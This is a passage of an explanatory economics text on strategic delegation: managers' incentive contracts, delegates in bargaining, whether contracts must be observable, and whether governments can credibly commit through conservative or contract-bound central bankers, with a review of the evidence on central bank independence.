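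A theory that allows so many outcomes can't predict much. Fershtman and Judd's model makes a definite prediction only because it is restricted to simpler contracts. They had practical reasons for this restriction. A firm knows its own profit and sales much better than its competitor's, and paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit might be illegal because it so clearly helps the firms collude.

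### What happened in the laboratory

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested that prediction in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), in which two firms chose quantities. Each owner could offer her manager either a contract that gave him an incentive to maximise profit or one that also included a bonus for sales. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, but they rarely did.

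The researchers consider the decision not to offer the bonus sensible. When only one manager had the bonus, the two managers didn't choose the quantities that the theory predicts, so the bonus wasn't worth offering.

In the numerical example, the owner who hires an aggressive manager expects her rival to cut output from 10 to 7.5. If the rival still makes 10, her manager will make 13.75 and she will earn about 86, compared with 100 if she had never hired him. She gains only if the rival cuts output to about 8.6 or less, which is more than half of the predicted cut. The rival earns 62.5 by staying at 10, when cutting to about 8.1 would have earned it about 66. A rival who dislikes being pushed around might well give up that small difference.

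Fershtman and Judd assume that contracts last a long time, so that managers learn one another's incentives and adjust to them. People in a laboratory have less time to do this than rivals in a real industry. Still, the result casts doubt on whether a rival will respond to the owner's manager in the way that is most profitable for the rival. Strategic delegation depends on this response, and the owner can't force it because she chooses only her own manager.

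### When both sides send somebody who won't give way

Two aggressive managers reduce each other's profits, but both firms go on selling. In a negotiation, two stubborn delegates can prevent the deal altogether.

The woman's car is worth 6,000 to her and 10,000 to the buyer. This time, suppose he can't make a final offer, and that if they haggled in person they would settle on 8,000, a gain of 2,000 each. Her brother won't sell for less than 9,000. But the buyer could send his aunt, who refuses on principle to pay more than 7,000 for a used car.

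| | The buyer comes himself | The buyer sends his aunt |
|---|---|---|
| The seller comes herself | 2,000 each | Seller 1,000, buyer 3,000 |
| The seller sends her brother | Seller 3,000, buyer 1,000 | Nothing for either |

In the quantity example, an owner did better to delegate no matter what her rival did. The seller, however, should send her brother only if the buyer is coming himself. If the buyer has already sent his aunt, the seller should go in person and accept 7,000. It therefore helps to appoint a delegate first and make sure the other side knows.

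If the seller and buyer decide at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. In one equilibrium, each sends a delegate with probability one half. The seller then gets either 3,000 or nothing if she sends her brother, and either 2,000 or 1,000 if she goes herself. Both choices average 1,500, so she has no reason to prefer either, and the same is true for the buyer. One time in four, the brother meets the aunt and nobody buys the car. On average, the seller and buyer each do worse than if neither had been able to send a delegate.

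Schelling describes the same danger in an imaginary society where anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". Face to face, whoever says it first wins. But if people bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives. Someone who can't receive letters then has an advantage, if everyone knows it. She can't learn of the other side's offer in time to hold back, so the other side has to take care to avoid incompatible offers.

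Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a model on Schelling's idea that people are bound by their demands because they lose something by backing down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. In other equilibria, the parties change their demands gradually and agree late.

The seller can reduce the risk of deadlock by sending somebody who badly wants a deal. Suppose she uses a dealer who keeps 5 percent of the price. He earns 450 if the car sells for 9,000 and 350 if it sells for 7,000, but nothing if there is no sale. He will almost always reach an agreement, though often a poor one for her. Schelling observes that when agents' rewards depend more on reaching an agreement than on its terms, their main concern is to keep the other side from committing itself to an impossible demand. So a delegate whose preferences differ from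 the seller's can leave her in a weaker position than if she had negotiated herself.

Once two stubborn delegates have met, both sides would like a way out, but they disagree about which one should give in. Schelling advises helping the other side find an excuse to give in. The aunt won't pay more than 7,000 for a used car, but she might pay 8,000 for one with four new tyres and a full tank, because she can tell herself that she has kept to her principle. But if the brother knows beforehand that a set of tyres will change her mind, he has less reason to take her limit of 7,000 seriously.

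## Must others be able to see what the delegate wants?

The car buyer offers 9,000 because he knows what the brother will refuse, and the rival firm makes only 7.5 units because it knows the owner's manager will make 15. But *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) points out that outsiders can't see most real contracts, although almost all applied work on strategic delegation assumes they can.

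### Secret orders

Suppose the owner secretly orders her manager to make 15 units instead of 10. The rival can't see the order, so it still makes 10. The price is then only 5 above cost, and she earns 75 instead of 100.

Telling the rival about the order wouldn't help, because if the rival believed her and cut its output to 7.5, she would secretly order only 11.25. She does best to have her manager produce what she would have produced herself, whatever the rival makes. Both firms therefore produce 10, the same as they would without the manager.

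Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that, in general, if nobody outside can see the contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them. The result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing somebody, such as getting him to work hard, and that the employer and the delegate have the same preferences about income and effort.

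Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and that a clause meant only to motivate a manager or share risk with him may then commit him as a side effect. Suppose everyone knows that managers in this industry waste materials worth 20 unless they earn a sales commission, and that the commission makes them act as if each unit cost 7.5 less than it does. Even without seeing the contract, the rival can expect the manager to make 15 units, so it makes 7.5. The owner could secretly drop the commission and have her manager make 11.25, but she would gain only 14 from the change in output and lose 20 in waste.

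### A report that is wrong one time in a hundred

Rivals often know something about each other's plans without being certain. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a slight chance of the rival misreading the first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. To see why, suppose the owner can order production of only 15 or 10 units, and the rival can make only 7.5 or 10.

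| | Rival makes 7.5 | Rival makes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager makes 15 | Owner 112.5, rival 56.25 | Owner 75, rival 50 |
| Manager makes 10 | Owner 125, rival 93.75 | 100 each |

Before it chooses, the rival receives a report of the owner's order that is correct 99 times out of 100. If the rival is certain that she ordered 15, it will treat a report of 10 as an error and still make 7.5. But then she would rather order 10 and earn 125, so the rival can't be certain that she ordered 15. If it is certain that she ordered 10, it makes 10 whatever the report, and her best order is 10. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. She earns 100 in it, even though the report is almost always correct.

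van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out random choices. Suppose the owner orders 15 units 99 percent of the time and 10 units otherwise. Half of all reports of 10 are now errors, so a rival that receives one has no reason to prefer either output. If it makes 7.5 about 49 percent of the time after such a report, and always after a report of 15, the owner earns about 112.3 from either order. She is therefore willing to choose at random, and she keeps nearly all of the 112.5 that she would earn if the rival could see her order perfectly.

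With these numbers, this equilibrium exists as long as the report is correct at least 80 percent of the time. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives a threshold of 75 percent for Bagwell's own example. In a third equilibrium, the owner orders 15 only one time in a hundred.

Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium where she usually orders 15. Oechssler and Schlag (1997) are less optimistic in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, which models large groups of players who gradually adjust their behaviour, for example by imitating whoever is doing well. Most of these processes can eliminate the leader's advantage, and in typical cases this is the only long-run outcome. Only one process always preserves the advantage, and Oechssler and Schlag consider its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

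Laboratory evidence favours van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, each time with a new partner. When the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, the number of leaders who tried to use their advantage rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10 percent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's argument requires followers to dismiss a surprising signal, but in the last round 19 of the 20 followers in each group acted as though the signal was true.

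The theory gives mixed answers in other settings. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, players can still get close to at least one outcome of perfectly visible commitment when there is a little noise. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, finds that choosing at random doesn't preserve the benefit of commitment for a leader who has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price. The leader will choose at random only if her two options are worth exactly the same to her, and the supplier can make one option better by cutting his price slightly. A delegate who names his own fee might cause the same problem.

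Rivals may also have to spend money to find out what the delegate wants. A rival that is already sure won't pay to check, and then the owner can safely change the delegate's instructions. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves everyone with the same payoffs as if looking were impossible. In contrast, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium with random choices that preserves the full value of commitment.

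### What a hidden delegate can still do

Suppose the car buyer can see that the brother has come to negotiate but doesn't know what price the brother will accept. As before, the buyer makes one final offer, either 6,100 or 9,000. If he thinks there is more than about a 26 percent chance that the brother would take 6,100, his best offer is 6,100.

But suppose the buyer also knows that the seller paid her brother 200 to come. If the brother were willing to accept 6,100, she would have wasted her money, because she could have accepted it herself. The buyer concludes that she sent her brother because he will hold out for more, so he offers 9,000. Game theorists call this forward induction, or working out what somebody intends from what they have already given up.

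Koçkesen and Ok analyse a bargain of this kind. They find a second equilibrium, in which the seller bargains in person because she expects the buyer to take any delegate for a soft one. They consider this unreasonable, since hiring somebody takes time and effort and is unlikely to be a mistake. They assume that anyone who meets an unexpected delegate looks for an equilibrium in which hiring him makes sense. If hiring is cheap enough, a delegator then always sends a delegate when the original game has a Nash equilibrium that she prefers to the subgame-perfect outcome and in which the other side acts sensibly at every stage.

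This is consistent with Katz's result, because even without the brother, it was a Nash equilibrium for her to refuse anything under 9,000 and for him to offer 9,000, though not a subgame-perfect one. But when two firms choose their outputs at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to make 10 units, so a firm gains nothing by hiring a manager whose aims its rival can't see.

The seller also has less reason to cheat than the owner of the firm, who can profit by secretly having the firm produce fewer than the 15 units its rival expects. Once the buyer offers 9,000, the seller gains nothing by secretly telling her brother to accept less, because he will accept that offer anyway.

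However, she doesn't lose anything by softening him either, and if the buyer offers 6,100 after all, she does better with a soft brother. Choosing a stubborn brother therefore fails one strict test of rationality, which removes any choice that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Koçkesen and Ok note that the arrangement passes this test if there is any chance, however small, that the buyer learns the brother's terms, because a stubborn brother then sometimes gets an offer that a soft one wouldn't.

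*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also finds that hidden delegation can help. Whether it does depends on how likely others are to observe it, whether the situation repeats, and whether the delegator gives her delegate instructions or incentives.

The probability of observation matters even between firms that choose output at the same time. Suppose the rival has an even chance of learning the owner's order for certain and otherwise learns nothing. If both can choose any output, her best order is 12 units. The rival expects this and makes 9 whether or not it sees the order, so she earns 108. She doesn't secretly order less because half the time the rival would find out and make more. In Bagwell's game the rival gets a report that is nearly always right but never knows whether this one is wrong, whereas here it knows when it has seen the truth. (The extreme case is a delegate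 that others can read completely, such as the computer programs in Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes as reading one another before they choose.)

Repetition helps because people can learn from what a delegate did before, even if they never see his contract. If the seller has many cars to sell, refusing 6,100 costs her 100 today, but she gains 2,900 if the next buyer hears about the refusal and offers 9,000 instead of 6,100.

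A delegate can either follow instructions for each situation or make his own decisions under incentives that pay him more for some results than for others. If the seller tells her brother to refuse anything under 9,000, the buyer has to believe that he would obey even if it meant losing the sale. The seller could instead let a dealer keep whatever he gets for the car above 8,900. He would then refuse 6,100 out of self-interest, and she would only need to know whether he had sold the car.

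*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) studies hidden contracts that pay a delegate based on what he does but not on what the other side did. These contracts can support fewer outcomes than contracts that depend on both. In bargaining, for example, they can make a delegate hold out for a high offer, but they can't make him accept a low offer and refuse a higher one.

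Delegates with secret contracts may also help two sides cooperate. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that if both sides can send such delegates, they can reach any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself. Some of these outcomes are better for both sides than the subgame-perfect outcome.

It isn't clear that people make the inference that Koçkesen and Ok expect of them. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment in which one person proposed how to divide some money and the other could accept or refuse. When the responder used a delegate whose terms the proposer couldn't see, the responder ended up with less, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment didn't test their theory, since the responder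 couldn't choose to play for himself and the proposer could therefore learn nothing from the delegate's presence. Still, a seller takes a risk if he sends a delegate and relies on the buyer to work out why.

### Who has to know?

The woman with the leaking roof doesn't need to tell anybody about her manager. He has the roof mended because the decision is his, and neither the rain nor her own temptation depends on what other people expect. She might prefer to keep the arrangement secret, because a builder who knew that the manager would pay up to 10 could charge more than 6. Odysseus's ropes would also have held him if the sirens hadn't known about them.

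A conservative central banker, on the other hand, helps only if people know that he is conservative. In the earlier example without shocks, a banker who gives output half of society's weight lowers inflation from 2 to 1 and society's loss from 4 to 2.5 if people know about him when they agree their wages. If they think he shares the government's preferences, they expect inflation of 2. He chooses about 1.33, output falls to about 0.67 below normal, and society's loss is 4.44. The hidden banker makes things worse because the government's own choice is already the best response to what people expect. The secret order for 15 units failed for the same reason.

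A published mandate, such as an inflation target, lets employers and workers know what central bankers are supposed to aim for before they agree on wages. Employers and workers still have to judge whether the bankers will follow it, and inflation figures alone may not be enough to tell. In the model, the conservative banker allows inflation of 2 after a bad harvest with ε = −3, while a banker with society's preferences allows inflation of 2 in an ordinary year, so someone who sees that figure but can't measure the harvest's effect can't tell which banker is in charge.

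The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve also publish how each member of their rate-setting committees voted. Members at a meeting face the same harvest and see largely the same forecasts, so people can infer, without measuring the shock, that a member who repeatedly votes for higher rates than the others probably dislikes inflation more. But a new member has no voting record, and if wage setters underestimate how much he dislikes inflation, output will be lower than it needs to be until they find out.

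## What stops the delegator from taking the decision back?

If the buyer offers 6,100 for the car, the brother refuses. But his sister can still phone him and tell him to accept, and she will, because she would rather have 6,100 than leave the car behind. A buyer who expects that call will offer 6,100 even if he knows the brother wants to refuse it.

Governments have a similar power over central bankers. They appoint the bankers, write their contracts and can change the laws they work under. Even if wage setters know exactly what a banker wants, they still have to judge whether the government will let him do it.

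### The same temptation in a new place

McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, where he treats the government and its central bank as a single decision-maker. The argument has four steps:

1. Once people have agreed their wages, the government would gain from inflation they didn't expect.
2. Nothing stops the government from breaking a promise of zero inflation, so people don't believe the promise.
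3. The central banker's contract is also the government's promise, and nothing stops the government from breaking that one either.
4. Breaking the contract brings the same benefit as breaking the promise about inflation.

People who don't believe the promise therefore have no reason to believe the contract.

The inflation example, without shocks, shows how much the government can gain by overruling the banker after people have agreed their wages, when their expectations of inflation are already fixed. With a conservative banker who gives output half of society's weight, people expect inflation of 1 and get it, and society's loss is 2.5. If the government overrules him, it will choose inflation of 1.5, which raises output to 0.5 and reduces the loss to ½[1.5² + (0.5 − 2)²] = 2.25. With Walsh's contract, which fines the banker 2 for every unit of inflation, people expect zero inflation, and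 the government can reduce its loss from 2 to 1 by overruling him.

| Who sets inflation | Expected inflation | Loss if the government doesn't interfere | Loss if it overrules the delegate | Gain from overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Conservative banker (λb = 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Banker with the ideal contract | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In general, the government gains (2 − πᵉ)²/4 by overruling the delegate, where πᵉ is expected inflation, so the more he lowers expected inflation, the more it gains. If people foresee that the government will overrule him, they expect inflation of 2, and the loss is 4, the same as if it had never appointed anyone.

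### A cost of changing the contract

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, studied a government that can change the contract only at a cost. The government announces a fine for inflation, people agree on their wages, and the government can then change the fine before the banker acts. The cost grows with the square of the change, so it is low for small changes.

Suppose that changing the fine by *x* costs the government ½*x*². If it announces a fine of 2 and people believe it, the government will cut the fine to about 1.33. The banker then allows inflation of 0.33, and the government's loss falls from 2 to 1.67, including the cost of the change. People foresee the cut, so they expect some inflation. In a single year, the government does best by announcing a fine of 2.4, which everyone knows it will cut to 1.6. Inflation is then 0.4 and the loss is 2.4.

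This is much better than the loss of 4 without a delegate. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) explains that a higher cost brings inflation closer to zero in Jensen's model, but inflation reaches zero only if the cost is infinite. If changes cost ten times as much, though, inflation is only 0.05 and the loss is 2.05.

More troublingly, Jensen shows that delegation can make reputation less effective at holding the government to its promise. Suppose people distrust the government for one year after a surprise, as in Barro and Gordon's model. Without a delegate, the government keeps a promise of zero inflation if it gives next year's losses at least half the weight of this year's. With a delegate and a cost of ½*x*² for changing the contract, cutting the fine gains it 0.33 instead of 1. But if people distrust it next year, its loss will be 2.4 instead of 4, because the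 contract is still costly to change. The punishment is therefore 0.4 instead of 2, and the government keeps its word only if it gives next year's losses at least 83 percent of the weight of this year's.

So in Jensen's model, delegation improves the outcome when people distrust the government, but it makes the ideal outcome harder to sustain.

### Would the government offer the contract at all?

In Jensen's model, the government announces a good contract and is then tempted to change it. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argues that the government wouldn't choose that contract in the first place. A banker who shares the government's preferences and pays no fine will choose the inflation the government wants, whatever people expect. Any fine would make him choose less than that, so the government sets the fine at zero. People then expect inflation of 2, so the contract achieves nothing.

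Bilbiie finds the same problem even when the government isn't tempted to raise output above normal. In the oil example, the government wanted to promise a mild slump in the second year, with inflation and output both at −2. His ideal contract would fine the banker for inflation in any year after one with low output. Since output was −4 in the first year, the second-year fine would be 4 per unit of inflation, and the banker would choose the promised slump. But by then the oil shock has passed, and the government has no reason to impose the fine.

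The argument depends on when the government sets the fine. In Bilbiie's proof, the government takes people's expectations as given, so it ignores how the fine affects them. If people saw the contract before agreeing their wages, and the government couldn't change it until the banker had acted, the government would take that effect into account and choose a fine of 2. Rotondi quotes a similar reply to McCallum from Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who say that changing the institution has to be costly only while existing wage contracts last.

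Bilbiie objects that assuming a binding constitution is "a solution by assumption". He also considers a government that dislikes changing the fine. If it starts with a fine of 2 and a change of *x* costs ½*x*², it cuts the fine by a third each year, to 1.33, then 0.89, then 0.59, while inflation rises towards 2. He concludes that such costs only postpone the problem. A later version, *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy*, repeats that the government would have to be infinitely averse to changing the contract to solve it. But the delay can be long. If changes cost ten times as much, the fine takes about 14 years to fall by half.

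In another paper, Bilbiie makes an exception for delegation based on a timeless policy, which is the policy a government would have wanted to commit itself to long ago, so it gives no special treatment to the year in which the government adopts it. He argues that such a policy is time-consistent, though in 2006 he had agreed with Jensen that a government still needs some way to bind itself to it.

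### How large must the cost be?

Jensen and Bilbiie both assume that a government loses almost nothing by making a very small change to the contract, which is why the government in their models always makes at least a small one. But some burdens are the same for any change. A government that wants to raise its central bank's inflation target by half a point still has to introduce a bill and get the votes to pass it.

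In the example without shocks, the government gains 1 by breaking the ideal contract and 0.25 by overruling the conservative banker. A fixed cost above 1 is therefore enough to protect the contract completely, but a fixed cost of 0.3 would protect only the banker. So a government that would face only a small fixed cost may do better with the conservative banker than with the ideal contract.

Even if small changes are easy to make, the government may be able to sustain zero inflation. Driffill and Rotondi (2003) argue in *Delegation of monetary policy* that delegation lets less patient governments do this. Their *Appendix to ‘Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation’* describes the method, in which the government announces a harsher fine than it needs and then applies the one that produces zero inflation.

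Suppose the government announces a fine of 2.5 every year and, as everyone expects, cuts it to 2. This change adds 0.125 to its loss each year. Because the added loss grows with the square of the change, the government can gain at most about 0.08 by cutting the fine further. If it did, people would distrust it the next year, and its loss that year would be 2.4 instead of 2.125. It therefore keeps inflation at zero if it gives next year's losses at least about 30 percent of the weight it gives this year's. Without a delegate, the weight would have to be at least 50 percent, and with Jensen's strategy of announcing a fine of 2 and keeping it, at least 83 percent. But people have to understand that the promise allows a cut to 2 and not a cut to 1.7.

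Rotondi relies on the banker's reputation instead. The government gains from softening the banker's contract only if he then creates more inflation. If he keeps inflation at zero anyway, the government has paid for the change without gaining anything.

Suppose people trust the banker's promise of zero inflation and the government cuts his fine from 2 to 1.33. By his own reckoning, he would gain only 0.11 from breaking the promise, since he would still pay a fine on any inflation. The next year, he would lose 0.72 because people no longer trusted him. He keeps his promise if he gives a loss next year at least about 15 percent of the weight he gives the same loss this year, so even an impatient government can rely on him. Under Rotondi's assumptions, the cost of changing the contract has to be high enough but never infinite.

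This answers McCallum's objection only if the banker has a reputation of his own to lose. A banker who expects the government to reward him for cooperating has much less reason to resist.

### Slower, costlier or easier to see

McCallum is right that a government can't escape its commitment problem merely by giving the decision to someone else. Delegation helps if taking the decision back is slower, more visible or more damaging to the government than breaking a promise. Alberto Alesina, whom Rotondi quotes, replied to McCallum that dismissing a conservative central banker is harder than going back on a policy announcement.

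Delay can be enough even if the government faces no penalty for the change. Suppose it needs a year to pass a law removing the banker, and wage agreements last less than a year. By the time the law passes, people will have agreed new wages that allow for higher inflation. The government will get inflation of 2 and no extra output. Its loss will rise from 2 to 4, so it has no reason to introduce the law. For the same reason, Kydland and Prescott wanted new policy rules to take effect only after two years. Such a delay can protect an inflation rule as well as it protects a central banker.

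A change may also need the consent of people who don't want it. Political scientists call them veto players. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008) cites work by Peter Moser and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, who found that delegation improves commitment when the veto players have different preferences.

A veto player protects a delegate only if he is less tempted than the government to raise inflation. Suppose the government can overrule the conservative banker only with the consent of a second chamber that, like the banker, gives output half the weight society does. When people expect inflation of 1, the chamber also wants inflation of 1, so it refuses. Without a delegate, the government could raise inflation without asking the chamber. But the chamber wouldn't protect the ideal contract. If people expected zero inflation, the chamber would want about 0.67, so it would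 agree to soften the contract.

Legal protection can also fail. Bilbiie gives McCallum's example of the gold standard, which the United States abandoned in practice but, by this account, never in law. He adds that New Zealand changed its central bank's inflation contract more than once.

Politicians can also regain influence by changing who makes the decisions, without overruling anyone. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, criticised proposals in the US Congress to have politicians appoint the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks or to take away those presidents' votes on monetary policy. The presidents tended to be tougher on inflation and further removed from pressure in Washington.

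McCallum supports independent central banks despite his objection to the contracts. When a central bank loosens policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation takes a year or two to follow, so an impatient policymaker tends to inflate too much. McCallum wants Congress to choose a price index and leave the Federal Reserve to keep it steady. This gives the decision to people who can take a longer view. But an impatient Congress would be just as tempted to take the decision back, so the arrangement works better if Congress can't do that before the next election.

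Third, delegation can make a breach easier to see. Suppose the government gains 1 by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses 2 next year if people notice. If people mistake the breach for ordinary bad luck half the time, the government will keep its promise only if it cares about next year as much as this year. If it has to overrule a central banker in public, people will always notice, and it will keep its promise even if it cares only half as much about next year as about this year.

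Rotondi reports that Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine, as well as Berthold Herrendorf, found that delegation improves credibility when people can see its terms but can't fully monitor policy. Jensen replied that this result comes from assuming that people can see changes to the terms. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff also pointed out that a government could secretly compensate the banker for his fines, so publishing the contract may not be enough.

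### Why not write the policy itself into law?

If a law can protect a central banker, it can also protect a policy. Perino therefore assumes that committing to a policy is exactly as hard as committing to a delegate, and asks whether delegation still has an advantage.

Suppose a government wants a tunnel and would have to pay a firm 5 to dig it. Once the tunnel is finished, the government would rather not pay. It can make its promise believable with a law that costs 5 to pass and another 5 to repeal, since repealing it to avoid the payment would save nothing.

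If the tunnel is certain to be worth 9, the law leaves the government 1 worse off than if it did nothing, since it pays 5 for the tunnel and 5 for the law. Passing a law that lets an official decide on the payment gives the same result, so McCallum is right in this case that delegation adds nothing.

Now suppose the tunnel is equally likely to be worth 16 or 2. The government must pass its law before it knows which, but everyone finds out before the firm starts digging. The law can't make the payment depend on the tunnel's value, perhaps because a court couldn't verify it. If the law promises 5 either way, the government is still 1 worse off on average. But an official can agree to pay for a tunnel worth 16 and refuse to pay for one worth 2. The government then gains 11 half the time, or 5.5 on average, which leaves 0.5 after the cost of the law.

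The government would spend 5 to bind itself to an official's decision, but not to a fixed payment. Perino's general result is that delegation makes a government willing to invest more in commitment, even though a delegate is no harder to overrule than a policy. For this to work, the official has to respond at least a little to the tunnel's value, and he mustn't be tempted to refuse payment after the firm has done the work.

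### A power to overrule in emergencies

Since a conservative central banker responds badly to large shocks, the government may want to keep some power over him. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule him, but with a penalty for doing so. The penalty should be large enough to deter the government in ordinary years, but small enough that it would still overrule him in a disaster.

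Suppose the government faces a penalty of 4 for overruling the banker, who puts half as much weight on output as society does. In a year without a shock, the government would gain only 0.25 by overruling him, so it leaves him alone. After a bad harvest with ε = −3, it would gain 1, which still isn't enough.

After a catastrophic harvest with ε = −12, the banker would like inflation of 5, which leaves output at −8. The government would prefer inflation of 7.5 and would gain 6.25 by imposing it. Overruling the banker costs it only 4, so he knows it would do so. He therefore raises inflation to 5.5, which he prefers to 7.5. The government would now gain only 4 by overruling him, no more than the cost, so it has no reason to do so.

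The government therefore gets a better response to the disaster without overruling the banker, and no one has to define an emergency in advance, as an escape clause would require. With shocks of the size assumed earlier, a harvest bad enough to make the banker give way happens in less than one year in a hundred, so expected inflation stays very close to 1.

If the penalty for overruling the appointee were only 0.1, he would have to give way even in ordinary years. Without shocks, people would expect inflation of about 1.4 instead of 1, and the government would lose much of the benefit of appointing him.

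However, a banker with Walsh's ideal contract already handles large shocks as society would like. The government's gain from overruling him is 1 after a good harvest, a bad harvest or a catastrophe, and all of it comes from surprise inflation. The government should therefore set the penalty for overruling him above 1, and it has no reason to make an exception for emergencies.

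## Have independent central banks borne the theory out?

According to Rogoff, a government that appoints a conservative central banker gets lower average inflation but larger swings in output and employment. McCallum's argument implies that it gets neither if it can easily overrule the banker. Economists have looked for these effects by comparing countries whose central banks are more or less independent of politicians.

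A central bank may be called "independent" because its leaders dislike inflation more than the public does, because it has a legal mandate such as an inflation target, or because long terms and protection against dismissal insulate its leaders from politics. The data often don't distinguish between these meanings. The table shows the earlier model's predictions for several combinations, with λ = 1, k = 2 and a shock variance of 13.5. A "typical swing" is a standard deviation.

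| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Typical swing in inflation | Typical swing in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government itself | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| An insulated banker who shares its preferences | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A conservative banker it can overrule at no cost | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| An insulated conservative banker (λb = 0.5) | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| An insulated banker with the ideal target or fine | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

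Insulation from politics achieves nothing by itself in the model, but it might in practice. If politicians inflate because they are impatient, as McCallum thinks, an official with the same goals who doesn't have to win the next election may do better.

### Lower inflation at no visible cost

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They scored each central bank's independence by averaging two earlier indices that other economists had built from central bank laws. The score therefore reflects each bank's legal mandate and legal insulation from politics, but not what its bankers wanted.

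They found that central banks under political control were more likely to produce high and variable inflation. But they found little evidence that political control affected the average level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

The result for average growth and unemployment fits the theory, in which output averages its normal level whoever is in charge. The result for their variability is a problem for Rogoff, because the conservative banker in the table makes output swing a third more than the government would.

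Conservative central bankers may make output more variable, but the effect may be hard to see because much of the variation in a country's output has nothing to do with how its central bank responds to supply shocks. If these other causes alone would produce a typical swing of 4, the total swing is about 4.4 when the government sets policy and 4.7 when the conservative banker does.

Alesina and Summers's inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's textbook chart of their results, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Over those 34 years, luck alone would typically put the measured swing for one country off by about 0.5. If we compared eight countries of each kind, the measured gap between the two groups would still typically be off by almost 0.3, which is as large as the gap we are looking for. A sample of this size could therefore easily miss a gap that size.

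Another possibility is that independent central bankers aren't conservative in Rogoff's sense. If they have a suitable inflation target or, as Mervyn King assumed, are content with normal output, they lower average inflation without making output less stable. But then inflation should vary as much as it would if the government set monetary policy, and Alesina and Summers found that it varied less.

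Politicians may also cause swings in inflation and output themselves, for example by cutting interest rates before an election. A central bank they can't control would avoid these swings. If it also responded too weakly to supply shocks, as Rogoff expected, the two effects on the stability of output might roughly cancel.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that independence and low inflation go together in rich countries, but much weaker evidence that a difference in preferences is the reason.

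### Does independence cause low inflation?

A public that hates inflation may punish politicians who cause it and also want an independent central bank. Independence and low inflation would then occur together even if independence had no effect on inflation. Adam Posen raised this objection in the 1990s, as did Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review of the evidence for the US Congress, that studies linking independence to low inflation may have found only the "proximate reason for low inflation, not the ultimate reason".

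The model shows why this objection is hard to answer. Suppose a society gives output a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. Without a delegate, its government produces average inflation of 1 and the same swings as the conservative banker in the table. We therefore can't tell from figures for inflation and output whether a country appointed somebody conservative or was conservative all along. The absence of larger swings in output doesn't help either, because both explanations predict larger swings.

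Comparing a country's inflation before and after it changes its central bank law can also mislead, because countries don't reform their central banks at random. They tend to do so in response to earlier reforms, elections, periods of inflation and pressure from their region. If a country reforms after an unusually bad burst of inflation, inflation may fall simply because the burst is over. The burst may also have made voters less tolerant of inflation, which alone could change what politicians do.

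A government thinking of copying another country's central bank needs to know which explanation is right. If the other country's voters keep inflation down, copying its law won't help much.

The Congressional Research Service also questions how researchers turn legal provisions into numbers, and it objects that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Alesina and Summers's inflation figures cover both, since most rich countries fixed their currencies to the dollar until the early 1970s. A central bank that must maintain a fixed exchange rate can't let its inflation differ much from its trading partners' for long, however independent it is. Low inflation during the fixed-rate years may therefore reflect the exchange rate more than the central bank's legal independence.

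### Independence on paper

Many countries have made their central banks legally more independent in recent decades. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, argue that such a reform should have only a modest effect where political constraints on politicians are either strong or weak. Where they are strong, politicians already have less opportunity to adopt bad policies, so there is less for the reform to prevent. Where they are weak, the reform doesn't change the politics that produced the bad policies. They expect a larger effect in countries between these extremes, where there are more bad policies to prevent and the reform is more likely to last.

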